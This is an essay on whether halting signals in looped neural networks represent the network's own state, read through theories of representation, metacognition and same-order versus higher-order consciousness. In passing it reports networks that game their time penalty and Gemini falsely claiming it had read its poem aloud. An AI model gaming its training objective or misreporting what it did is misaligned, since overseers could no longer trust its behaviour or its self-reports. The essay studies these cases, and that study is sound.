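Testing whether a stopping signal tracks the network's state requires varying the state while keeping the input the same. Measuring the signal across many inputs isn't enough, because it can match the settling time on each one without depending on the state. Suppose a network settles after three updates on easy inputs and after nine on hard ones. A halting unit that responds only to the input's difficulty and the number of updates so far could stop the network at exactly those points. But if an experimenter starts the network near its fixed point on a hard input, so that it settles after two updates, this unit still stops it after nine.

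An experimenter can test whether a network uses a signal by holding the signal at a fixed value and checking whether later behavior changes. Showing that the network uses the signal because it correlates with the network's state requires a further test, such as retraining the network with a signal that no longer correlates with the state. If the network comes to depend on the scrambled signal just as much, the correlation wasn't the reason. In the networks that "cheated" on their time penalty, for example, the high first halting value affected both the penalty and the answer, but training produced that value because it lowered the penalty, not because the first output was good.

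A signal that represents something can be correct or incorrect. The philosopher Shea defends his general theory of representation by relying on cases where misrepresentation explains failure. People with delusions, for example, run into trouble partly because they misrepresent the world. Brain damage can also change behavior, but the explanation there may be the brain's physical state rather than what it represents. The same distinction applies to a halting unit. If random errors in its weights make it stop the network at arbitrary moments, the damage explains the failure. If it stops the network on a wrong answer because the network's state closely resembles those of right answers, it is more natural to say that the signal misrepresented something.

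### Five possible contents

A halting signal might mean that the input is hard, that the state has stopped changing, that the answer is probably right, or that more steps are not worth the computation. It might also be only an instruction to stop. The table uses different runs on a single Sudoku to show that three of these conditions don't always hold together.

| Condition of the run | Has the state stopped changing? | Is the answer right? | Are more steps pointless? |
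|---|---|---|---|
| At rest on the solution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solution found and stable, other activity still changing | No | Yes | Yes |
| At rest on a wrong answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wandering among wrong answers indefinitely | No | No | Yes |
| Moving from a wrong answer towards the solution | No | No | No |

"This input is hard" is either true in all five runs or false in all five, because the puzzle is the same. "Stop" is a command, so it can't be true or false.

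The training target favors some of these contents over others. TRM's halting unit was trained on whether the answer was right, so a high value is a mistake when the network has settled on a wrong answer, though it would be correct for a settling detector. PonderNet's prediction loss compares stopping with continuing, which favors "more steps are pointless". The linear reader that Logan trained comes closest to a signal about the network itself, because its training labels come from the network's own later loops and record whether the most probable token would still change, regardless of which token is correct.

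The way a signal is used can suggest a different meaning from the one suggested by its training. When researchers use TRM's halting unit to choose among several attempts at one puzzle, they treat its value as a sign of which answer is right. When a program uses the value only to end a loop, "more steps are pointless" describes its role as well as "this answer is right" does. Neither use determines the value's scale. If an engineer squared every halting value and lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, each run would stop at the same step as before. Only the training target gives a reason to interpret 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right.

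In HRM, the halt value alone can be read as "this answer is probably right", while a halt value higher than the continue value can be read as "more steps are not worth it".

In ACT, whether further steps are worth taking also depends on the time penalty used in training. The trained halting unit still stops the network at the same point even if computing time later no longer matters. An experimenter could therefore freeze a network and train two halting units on it with different penalties. If both units detect settling, the penalty should at most change how still the state has to be, and the units should rank the same states in the same order. A different ranking would show that at least one of them responds to something other than settling.

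### Signals about another representation

Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that even a simple signal can be a metarepresentation. His example is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. A 2014 blog post with the same title describes the experiments that linked this quantity to dopamine neurons. Schultz and colleagues worked with monkeys that were used to getting a reward, such as a squirt of juice, about a second after a cue. When the reward came without the cue, the neurons fired more. When it followed the cue, they responded to the cue but not to the reward. When the cue came and the reward didn't, their firing dropped at the moment the reward was due.

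An animal that expects four drops of juice and gets seven has an error of +3, and so does one that expects none and gets three. The signal is the same because both expectations were three drops too low, so it doesn't represent the reward itself. On Shea's account, the signal has both indicative content, that the expected reward differs from the feedback by a certain amount, and imperative content, to revise the expectation in proportion. If the first animal corrects a tenth of the error, its expectation rises from 4 drops to 4.3.

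Shea counts a signal about a representation as a metarepresentation only if the content of that representation is part of what makes the signal correct. The blog post illustrates this with two remarks about a price tag. The remark that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is about the tag but not its content, whereas "that's more than I was planning on spending" is about the price on it.

By this standard, a signal that meant "my state has stopped changing" would be about the network but would not be a metarepresentation, because activity can stop changing regardless of what it represents. TRM's halting value is a better candidate. TRM keeps its current answer in a separate part of its state, and a high halting value is correct only if that answer is right.

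The separate answer matters because it makes clear what the signal would be about. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* notes that in the model behind Shea's argument, a single number represents the expected reward for a behavior, and the error signal indicates that this number is inaccurate. In a looped language model, the gate reads a state made up of many values, with no separate answer among them. The nearest equivalent is probably the next-token probabilities.

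TRM's signal still differs from a reward prediction error in two ways. First, the brain compares an expectation with feedback that has arrived, whereas TRM's halting unit never receives the solution. The training program compared answers with solutions, and the unit only predicts how that comparison would turn out. This difference may not matter, because a prediction can have the same correctness condition as a measurement. Second, a prediction error changes the expectation it is about, whereas a halting value leaves the answer unchanged, so its imperative content is at most "keep this answer".

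A bigger problem is that "my answer is probably right" is hard to distinguish from "this grid is probably the solution". The second is about the Sudoku, not the network's representation of it, yet both are true in the same cases. We therefore can't use a correctness condition to choose between them, and Shea's argument needs a further reason to prefer the first.

Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, rejects Shea's conclusion even for prediction errors. She argues that they are evaluations, which a system uses to adjust itself and which have a different function and different standards from representations. That description suits Ouro's gate, whose output is useful for stopping even though its training target keeps it from being an accurate probability that the computation is finished. It suits TRM's halting unit less well, because a value of 0.8 is inaccurate if only half of the many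 answers that receive it are right, even if it is still useful for choosing among attempts.

### Monitoring without self-representation

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that a process can control or monitor another without being about it. Attention controls perception, but nobody takes attention to be a representation of perception. The brain also monitors perceptions outside the focus of attention for anything relevant, but this monitoring concerns what the perceptions represent in the world, not the perceptions as mental states.

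Carruthers and Williams' main example is a test in which monkeys judge, for instance, which of two lines is longer. A correct choice earns a reward and a wrong one brings a boring delay, but the monkey can also opt out and go straight to the next trial. Most macaques opt out more often when the judgment is harder, and some researchers conclude that the animals are aware of their own uncertainty. Carruthers and Williams think the monkeys only need to expect that choosing will probably turn out badly. Capuchin monkeys began to use the opt-out well only when the task had six options instead of two, which cut the chance of a lucky guess from 50% to below 20%. This fits the idea that the animals respond to risk.

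We face a similar choice in interpreting a halting unit. PonderNet's prediction loss pushes a halting value down when continuing has a lower expected loss than stopping, so we can describe a low value as "stopping now will probably turn out worse than continuing" without mentioning the network's state. One reply is that a Sudoku with a single solution involves no risk of its own. Any uncertainty about the outcome comes from the network's processing, so an accurate estimate of the risk has to reflect that processing. Carruthers and Williams could answer that depending on a process is not the same as representing it. They would be right, but they would be conceding that the signal carries information about the network's own condition and that the system uses it.

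Carruthers and Williams don't require a representation to classify its object correctly. Someone who sees a shadowy shape in the forest can think "that might be dangerous" without recognizing it as a bear. Similarly, a system could represent its own state without representing it as a mental state, but it would still have to represent that state. Proust (2019) sets a weaker requirement, arguing that agents can pursue informational goals and monitor their progress reliably without representing their mental states as such. Proust calls this ability procedural metacognition. As *The Extension of the Indicator-Function of Feelings* summarizes the view, metacognitive feelings appraise the process behind a thought, not its content, and prompt the agent to approach or avoid something.

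If a number can take the place of a feeling, Proust's account is a good description of a halting unit that detects settling. But it may also describe an ordinary convergence rule, which monitors a process and controls it. Proust could exclude the rule because it serves the engineer's goal, not the system's, but an engineer also chose the loss that trained the halting unit. A better test might be whether the rest of the system relies on the signal to do its own task. A rule that only saves computing time would fail that test.

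Carruthers and Williams also cite an experiment by Nicholson and colleagues, who gave people both an opt-out task like the monkeys' and a confidence-rating task. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. Autistic participants did as well as others on the opt-out task but worse on the confidence ratings. Carruthers and Williams conclude that the opt-out task probably isn't metacognitive, though they concede that people might have two separate metacognitive abilities. Researchers could run a similar comparison on a language model with a gate. They could ask the model the same question repeatedly, have it state its confidence each time, and check whether the gate's values predict the stated confidence. If the values don't predict it, the gate's information probably doesn't influence what the model reports.

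### Where the signal goes

In ACT, the program that runs the network uses the halting values to decide when to stop the updates and how to weight the states it averages and carries forward. The network receives only the averaged state, the next input, and a flag that marks the first update on each input. Graves did not feed the number of updates back into the network.

The network could still learn to count its updates, using a unit that resets to 1 whenever the flag is on and adds 1 at each later update. But the program averages this unit's value along with the rest of the state, so runs of different lengths can pass on the same value. Three updates with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 give 2.5, and so do four updates with half the weight on the first and half on the last. The counter then resets when the flag comes on for the next input, so the network loses the old value unless it copies it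 to another unit at that same update. If nearly all the weight falls on the last update, as Graves says it tends to in trained networks, the average is close to the true count. But none of Graves's tasks rewards a network for recording how long it took.

A record of settling time also requires more than one resting state for the same answer, because a single resting state is the same however long the network took to reach it. A counter that stops when the rest of the activity stops would meet this requirement, since its final value would differ for each settling time. A counter that keeps running would also record time, but then the full state would never reach a fixed point.

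A convergence rule affects the network only by ending the loop. Some early-stopping methods for transformers without loops may leave more of a trace. In these models, each layer stores information about a token for use in processing later tokens, but if a token stops early, the layers it skips store nothing for it. Logan describes a system called CALM that fills this gap by copying the token's last state to the skipped layers. The information stored for those layers then all derives from a single state, which the model could in principle detect when processing later tokens, though this doesn't establish that it learns to do so.

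### Reporting how long it took

Suppose a language model with a halting unit reports that the last question took it a long time. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and is linked to it by a causal process. In one of their examples, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then claimed to have read it aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They conclude that the report most likely imitated what human writers say about their work.

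Comșa and Shanahan's positive example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The model has no direct access to this setting. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote a strange sentence about stampeding hordes and answered "high". The temperature influenced the sentence, which influenced the answer, so the report meets their causal condition. They chose representative examples and didn't measure how often the answers were right.

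The same condition separates several ways of reporting ponder time. A model might judge from the wording that the question was hard and infer that it took a long time. The report could be accurate, but the ponder time would not have helped produce it, because the question would have caused both. The causal chain is complete if the program writes the number of updates into the model's input, or if the network keeps its own count and the words of the report depend on that count.

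The last two cases differ in who else has access to the information. Traditional accounts of introspection include privileged access, a person's ability to learn about their own mental states in a way that others can't. Comșa and Shanahan deliberately leave this out of their definition. Another model could judge the temperature from the same sentence about elephants, and anyone could read a count in the input. Comșa and Shanahan note that one model can take over another's conversation and continue as if it had been there all along, so they asked for the sentence and the judgment in a single response. That makes it more plausible that one system produced both, but doesn't give that system better access than an outsider who reads the response.

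Comșa and Shanahan also discuss an experiment on privileged access by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own behavior and that of other models in hypothetical situations. The models predicted themselves better, though the advantage was small and held only for short tasks. To run a similar experiment on ponder time, researchers could train two models to predict how many updates the first one makes on each question. If the first model predicts its own count better than an equally capable second model trained on the same examples, that would suggest it has information the text doesn't contain.

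### Disturbing the state and clamping the signal

An experimenter can test the causal link by changing a model's activity directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) inserts representations into language models and looks at how the models' reports about themselves change. Because the researchers know what they inserted, they can check whether a report is accurate. They conclude that the models have a limited, functional form of introspective awareness, but that it is highly unreliable and usually fails. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the models tested. The experiment shows that some reports depend on the model's internal state, but it doesn't test whether models can report that they have settled or how long they took.

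Several experiments on stopping signals have already varied the state while keeping the input fixed. Huginn's convergence rule stopped it one or two loops sooner when it started from the previous token's final state. HRM either solved a puzzle quickly or got stuck on it, depending on where it started. When random noise sent copies of TRM along different paths, its halting unit could pick out the good answers among them. These results are good evidence that stopping signals can carry information about the state and not just about the input.

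They don't identify which property of the state a halting unit responds to. To find out, an experimenter could create the conditions in the table above. For example, a network started in the basin of a wrong attractor will settle on a wrong answer. A high halting value there would favor "my state has stopped changing" or "more steps are pointless", while a low one would favor "this answer is probably right". The experimenter could then settle the network on the right answer and disturb only activity that doesn't affect the answer. If the halting value drops, the unit is sensitive to movement in the state. The disturbance must be small enough to keep the state similar to those seen in training, because the unit's response to a very unusual state may mean little.

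Another test is to move a settled state into a run on a different input. In networks that receive the input at every loop, such as Logan's, a state that is settled for one input is usually not settled for another. But a halting unit that reads only the state gives the same value immediately after the move as before, and can respond to the mismatch only after another update changes the state. A residual test would detect the mismatch immediately because it also depends on the input.

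Clamping the halting signal tests its effects instead of its causes. Engineers do something similar when they make RecurTrace's halting unit allow at least two loops, or make HRM run for a random minimum number of passes in part of its training. Those studies measured accuracy, but the same intervention could test whether the system has any information about its own stopping. An experimenter could force the network to stop early or late, then check whether this changes its next ponder time or its answer when asked how long it took. In ACT, changing a halting value also changes the weights in the average, so the experimenter would have to set the number of updates and the weights separately.

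Running extra updates after the network has settled is an especially clean test. At an exact fixed point, these updates don't change the state, so they can't affect later behavior that depends only on the state. If the network still reports a longer time, either part of its activity was still changing or the count came from outside the network.

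## Same-order awareness or a separate monitor

If a network correctly reported how long it had taken to settle, the report might draw on a stopping signal that is part of the state it concerns, or on one produced by a separate monitor. Philosophers debate the same two possibilities for conscious mental states, and they have worked out what "part" and "separate" could mean. They rarely discuss halting units or settling time, so applying their criteria to neural networks takes some extrapolation.

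The answer can't show whether a network is conscious. Mudrik (2025) describes a public debate in 2022 between proponents of five theories of consciousness, including higher-order theory, and finds that the field hasn't converged on any of them. The criteria can still help classify stopping signals, because they specify what would have to be true for a signal to belong to the state itself.

### Rosenthal, Lycan, Kriegel and Van Gulick

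Higher-order and same-order theories start from the same argument, which Kriegel takes from Lycan in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness* (2007). If a person is completely unaware of a mental state, that state is unconscious, so a conscious state is one its subject is aware of. Being aware of something involves representing it, so the subject must represent the state. First-order theorists reject the first premise.

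For Rosenthal, the representation of a mental state is a thought about it, while for Lycan it is more like a perception, produced by an inner monitor directed at the mind rather than the world. On both theories, the representation and the state it represents could each occur without the other.

Rosenthal adds that the subject must not have reached the thought by conscious inference, which excludes a desire someone learns about from a psychiatrist. A causal process can still lead from seeing a tree to having a thought about seeing it, because he counts the awareness as immediate as long as nothing seems to the subject to come between the two.

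Kriegel finds this unconvincing and repeats an objection from the philosopher Kobes. If training made a person aware of the inference that produces these thoughts, Rosenthal's account implies that the person's perceptions would stop being conscious, which is hard to believe. Kriegel thinks the awareness seems immediate because it is. He defines a same-order theory as one in which the representing state and the represented state have a constitutive relation, meaning that the relation is part of what they are.

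In Van Gulick's version, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain recruits it into a larger, globally integrated state, and the self-awareness lies in how that larger state is organized. Van Gulick (2022), in *Consciousness and Self-awareness*, combines this idea with global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes conscious information available to many processes at once. He argues that these widely shared states always involve some implicit self-awareness. According to Closer To Truth, it is disputed whether theories that place self-awareness within the conscious state are variants of higher-order theory or rivals to it.

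### Parts, sums and complexes

On the simplest same-order theory, the two states are identical, so a conscious perception of a tree represents both the tree and itself. Kriegel sees a difficulty with this, because a state can't cause itself, and scientific accounts of representation usually require the thing represented to help cause the representation, as a tree helps cause a photograph of it.

Another option is that the awareness is logically part of the state. For example, being glad that the weather is nice includes believing that it is nice, so the belief isn't a further mental act. But this doesn't solve the problem of causation, since the gladness doesn't cause the belief it includes.

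Kriegel therefore considers states with two parts, one of which represents the other. Causal relations between two aspects of one thing seem possible, since a hard-boiled egg is hard because someone boiled it. But this view may now differ from higher-order theory only in wording. Both theories describe a perception and an awareness of it, and the same-order theorist just calls the pair a "conscious state".

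Kriegel distinguishes a complex from a mere sum to make the difference between same-order awareness and a separate monitor real. A mere sum exists as long as its parts do, but a complex also needs its parts to stay connected in a certain way. A molecule is a complex because it stops existing when its bonds break, even if every atom survives. Kriegel proposes that in a conscious state, a real psychological process integrates the perception with the awareness of it, somewhat as the brain binds the sight and sound of a car into one perception. The integrated whole should have effects that the two parts wouldn't have if they merely occurred together, so experiments could in principle detect the integration.

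The mere sum of a perception and a judgment about it doesn't seem to be enough for consciousness. Kriegel imagines a person with blindsight who can prompt herself to judge what is in front of her, and can also make judgments about her own mind. She might have a perception and a judgment about that perception, yet the perception would remain unconscious.

By these distinctions, a stopping signal is same-order if it is identical with the state it concerns, if it is a part the state couldn't lack, or if a real process joins the two into a complex. It comes from a separate monitor if the state causes it and nothing else unites them.

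### Four places for a stopping signal

The table applies the question to four arrangements. "State" here means the activity that the network's update changes. The error column assumes that the signal has content that can be incorrect, which is open to doubt.

| Arrangement | Where is the signal? | Could the state exist without it? | Can it be wrong about the state? | What uses it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
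| Residual in the units' own dynamics | Spread across the units, as the difference between each unit's drive and its activity | Not with the same connections and input | No | Each unit, to change its own activity |
| Halting unit that reads the state | In the output of one unit | Yes | Yes | The program that ends the loop |
| Stopping rule in outside code | In the program's memory | Yes | Yes | The program that ends the loop |
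| Second area that judges the first | In the second area's activity | Yes | Yes | Other areas, for example to accept a memory or search again |

The residual is a relation between the state, the connections and the input, though nothing needs to calculate it. A unit with an activity of 0.6 has a residual of zero if its drive is also 0.6. If a change in the input raises the drive to 0.8, the residual becomes 0.2 before the activity has changed.

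The halting unit and the outside rule differ here only in location, which depends partly on how the code is organized. If a programmer moved the halting unit's weighted sum from the file that defines the network to the program that runs it, every number would stay the same and the network would stop at the same point. It would be strange if the move changed whether the network was aware of its own state.

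A convergence rule can stop the network when its state is changing only slightly but hasn't settled, while a halting unit can misclassify a state as one it learned to stop on.

The second area is the best candidate for a monitor in the ordinary sense, because it has its own activity and can evaluate the first area's pattern by a standard the first area doesn't use.

### The case for a single state

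The residual is the best candidate for a same-order signal. No process has to run from the state to the residual, so the residual can't arrive late or reflect an earlier state. It also can't occur without the state. Same-order theorists claim both advantages for conscious awareness. Rosenthal himself grants that if awareness of a state were internal to that state, nothing could come between them. Kriegel points out that a state that represents itself may misrepresent its own properties, but not its own existence.

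A defender can also make a case for the halting unit, since it belongs to the same network as the activity it reads and often learns together with it. At any moment, the unit's weights and the rest of the network's state determine its value. So with those weights fixed, the network can't be in a given state without the corresponding halting value, much as a person can't be glad about the weather without believing it is nice.

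The halting unit may not have to read the whole state to represent it. Kriegel suggests that a part of a conscious state could represent the whole by representing another part, though he thinks this works only if the whole is a complex. A painting can show a cabinet by showing its front door because the door and the frame have to fit together for the cabinet to function. TRM's halting unit reads only the activity that holds the current answer, but one could say that it represents the condition of the whole network this way, if the network is a complex.

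Van Gulick's theory might also apply to Hopfield's memories, where even activity across the pattern is the sign of a correct recall. If self-awareness can be implicit in a pattern's organization, this looks like a simple example.

### Having a property without representing it

These arguments show that the state has some property related to settling or correctness, but not yet that it represents that property.

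A cup of coffee cools at a rate proportional to the difference between the room's temperature and its own. Apart from a constant, the equation has the same form as the one for a unit in Sussillo and Barak's networks, with the room's temperature in place of the drive. The temperature difference is a residual that disappears once the coffee stops cooling, but the coffee doesn't represent the fact that it is still cooling. If having a residual were enough for self-representation, many inanimate things would represent themselves.

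Hopfield gives a biological example that is closer to the evenly active memory. A cell can't check a finished protein against the genes. But working proteins fold into compact shapes and most faulty ones don't, so the cell's enzymes can recognize the faulty ones by shape and destroy them. A compact fold is good evidence that the cell built the protein correctly, but it is the enzymes that respond to this evidence, not the protein. A memory's even activity is likewise evidence that it is correct, but something else has to respond to it as evidence.

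A same-order theorist could reply that something can be a representation even if it can't be wrong. The sentence "I am here now" is true whenever someone says it, yet it means something. A blog post, *Same-Order Theories and the Failure of Phenomenal Intimacy*, explains how the philosopher Kidd uses such sentences as a model for self-representation. On his account, a conscious state's representation of itself can't lack an object, just as "I" can't fail to refer to the speaker.

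The comparison only weakly supports the case for the residual. The words "here" and "now" get their meaning partly from their use in sentences that can be false, such as "the train is here now". A unit's residual is always exactly the difference that moves the unit, so it has no other uses in which it could misinform anything.

### One network, several states

A halting unit's value can be wrong, which makes it a better candidate for a representation. But the comparison with gladness fails, because being glad about nice weather by its nature includes a belief about the weather, while a state has a particular halting value only because of the weights training happened to produce. With the constant b set to zero, the same state (1, ½) gives a halting value of 0.82 if both weights are 1, and 0.18 if both are −1.

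The unit and the activity belong to one network, but this doesn't help. Kriegel makes a similar point about bodies. People represent some states of their own skin, but those states don't become conscious just because the skin and the representation belong to the same organism.

Defining a network's state to include the halting signal doesn't settle whether the signal is a separate monitor, because any monitor can be included in the same way. If the state is the full set of activity values, it includes the halting unit's activity by definition. But someone could also include the second brain area, or the memory of the program that runs the loop, and call the collection one state. Widening the boundary this way creates a mere sum, because it changes nothing about how the parts interact.

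The same-order reading faces a dilemma if a signal represents a state partly because the state causes it, since the signal must then be distinct from the state. The halting unit meets this condition because it is a separate readout. The residual is close enough to the state for a same-order theory, but it isn't distinct from the state, and nothing suggests that it represents anything.

The halting value and the activity can be distinct and still belong to one state if that state is a complex with both as parts. A defender of this view has to find a process that integrates them. The obvious candidate is the end of the loop, where the activity determines what the answer is, the halting value determines when it comes out, and both are needed to produce that answer at that time. But a convergence rule in outside code can also determine when the answer comes out, and so can a person who watches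 the output and presses a key. Kriegel seems to require more than a joint effect, because he describes integration as replacing two contents with a single one that includes both.

A designer could get closer by feeding the halting value back into the network. Suppose a Sudoku network received its halting value as an extra input at every pass, and learned to change doubtful grids more than promising ones. Its later activity would then depend on both the grid and the halting value, which would help it solve the puzzle as well as save time. But it isn't clear whether this would be one complex state or two states that influence each other, because Kriegel's definition requires a real connection between the parts but doesn't specify how close it has to be.

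### Errors within a single state

Even if the halting unit and the activity form one state, that would make less difference than it might seem, because an objection first raised against higher-order theories also applies here.

A person's visual system might represent a tomato as red while a higher-order thought represents the perception as one of green. If the person experiences green, the thought alone determines what the experience is like, even though the theory was meant to explain experience by a relation between the thought and the perception. The problem is worse if the thought occurs without any perception.

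Same-order theories were supposed to avoid this problem, because a complex can't exist without both of its parts, so the representing part always has something to represent. Weisberg (2008), in *Same old, same old*, argues that this isn't enough, and that same-order theories also give the two parts separate roles in producing an experience. One part can still misrepresent the other. According to *Subjective Consciousness*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by Kriegel, his theory implies that if a state represents a tomato as having one color but represents itself as attributing another, the color experienced is the one in the self-representation. One part of the state therefore determines what the experience is like, as the higher-order thought does in higher-order theories.

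If a halting unit's value is 0.95 while the network is moving away from the right answer, the value is misleading whether we call the unit a monitor or part of the state. The program stops the loop either way. Counting the signal as part of the state guarantees only that there is some activity for the signal to represent, which is not in doubt in a running network.

Weisberg also tests Van Gulick's proposal that self-awareness can be implicit in a widely integrated state. He imagines a person whose unrecognized jealousy affects their mood, judgments, speech and heart rate, which in turn change the jealousy. Many processes respond to the state, so it seems to meet Van Gulick's standard, yet the person is not aware of it at all. Similarly, even if a settling signal influenced every part of a network, that wouldn't show that the network was aware of having settled.

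Kidd uses a comparison with "I am here now" to answer Weisberg, but the blog post objects that a higher-order theorist could use it too, because a separate thought could refer to one's current state the way "now" refers to the current time. The post also denies that higher-order theories depend on a relation between two existing states. On its reading, to have an experience is to seem to oneself to be in a certain state, so a thought about a perception that doesn't exist is no special problem. This defense is consistent, but it makes the monitored state less important than the monitor's output.

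The post also gives the example of learning a word such as "tannin", which seems to change how wine tastes. The new concept may allow new higher-order thoughts about unchanged taste states, or it may change the taste states themselves. According to the post, the first possibility would support a higher-order theory, but the question is open. Engineers can deliberately produce both situations in a neural network, which suggests an experiment.

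### Adding a gate and removing it

When Popescu and colleagues fitted new gates to frozen looped transformers, the networks' states did not change. So the gate's signal is neither identical to the state nor an essential part of it.

This arrangement is close to a working model of a higher-order theory, because the monitor doesn't change the state it monitors. It also illustrates one of Kriegel's objections. If becoming conscious changes nothing within a state, it seems to give the state no new effects, and any difference in behavior comes from the monitor. Rosenthal accepts much of this, since he thinks that whether a state is conscious doesn't affect its role in planning and reasoning.

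Joint training seems to tie the states more closely to the gate, because the network would have learned different states without it. Ignoring the gate after training tests whether the states still depend on it. Popescu and colleagues did this when they ran trained networks through all six loops and measured accuracy after each one. In these networks, each state depends only on the previous state and the weights of the repeated block, so ignoring the gate doesn't change the sequence of states.

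The dependence is therefore historical, like a stone arch's dependence on the wooden frame that supports it during construction. The frame explains the arch's shape but isn't part of the arch, which stands without it once complete.

ACT is a harder case, because its halting values also serve as weights in the average state that the network carries to the next input. Removing the halting unit would therefore change later states. But earlier halting values can help cause a later state without being part of it, as a loud noise can contribute to a headache.

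A defender could reply that a thing's history is sometimes part of what makes it the kind of thing it is. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, although a lamp could do the same damage. Some theories of representation similarly hold that what a state represents depends on the learning or evolution that shaped it. Suppose one network got its weights from joint training with a gate, and another got identical weights by accident. The two would go through the same states, but perhaps only the first network's states would have the function of informing a gate.

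This is the strongest argument that joint training matters philosophically. It suggests that a state's history can affect its content even when it doesn't affect the activity. But a state whose function is to inform a gate carries information for the gate. The gate is still a separate mechanism that reads the state, and nothing in this history makes the state represent itself.

The experiments with gates can't exclude a complex, because the parts of a complex may exist separately, as atoms can exist outside a molecule. To test for a complex, an experimenter would have to look for processing that depends on the activity and the halting value together. In the networks of Popescu and colleagues, the only candidate is the end of the loop. Their networks trained without a gate also show that a state can carry good information about whether an answer is ready even though no monitor helped to shape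 it.

### Networks that bet on other networks

The psychologist Cleeremans and his colleagues built neural networks to explore the link between self-monitoring and consciousness. One network learns a task, and a second-order network receives that network's activity and learns to bet on whether its answer is right. They argue that a brain becomes conscious by learning to represent its own activity to itself. The wiring resembles that of two-circuit confidence models and of Hopfield's receiving area.

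A second-order network of this kind is a separate monitor by the criteria above, because the first network can perform its task without it and the bet can be wrong. If betting errors also changed the first network's connections, the two networks would be more like a network with a jointly trained gate, but the added dependence would again come from past training.

Higher-order theories require a separate monitor, but how well these networks fit depends on the version of the theory. Rosenthal's version requires a thought about a mental state, and a network's prediction that its answer is right may not be about a mental state at all. Lycan's version fits better because its monitor is like perception and needs no such thought.

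But Lycan's theory needs a restriction to keep it from applying too widely. If monitoring alone made a state conscious, a person who perceived the inner condition of a stone would make that condition conscious. Lycan answers that people use the word "conscious" only for mental states they are aware of. So we can't apply his theory to a monitored network until someone shows that the network's activity is mental. Kriegel considers the restriction arbitrary. On a higher-order theory, monitoring doesn't change the monitored state, so it is hard to see why the kind of state should matter.

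Hopfield comes closest to connecting settling with a conscious feeling. He describes trying to remember an actress's name, giving up, and having a name come to mind half an hour later, completely certain that it is right. The search had continued without his awareness. He proposes that the area receiving the settled pattern checks it, and that a strong result would account for the feeling of "Aha!" This explains how the feeling could track correctness, but not why there is a feeling at all.

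The check could itself be unconscious. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science discusses cases in which unconscious thinking solves a problem, and infers that something must have unconsciously monitored the steps for relevance. It concludes that the awareness in higher-order theories is "plainly different from metacognition". If that is right, then even if a higher-order theory is true, a second network could evaluate the first one perfectly while both networks' states remained unconscious.
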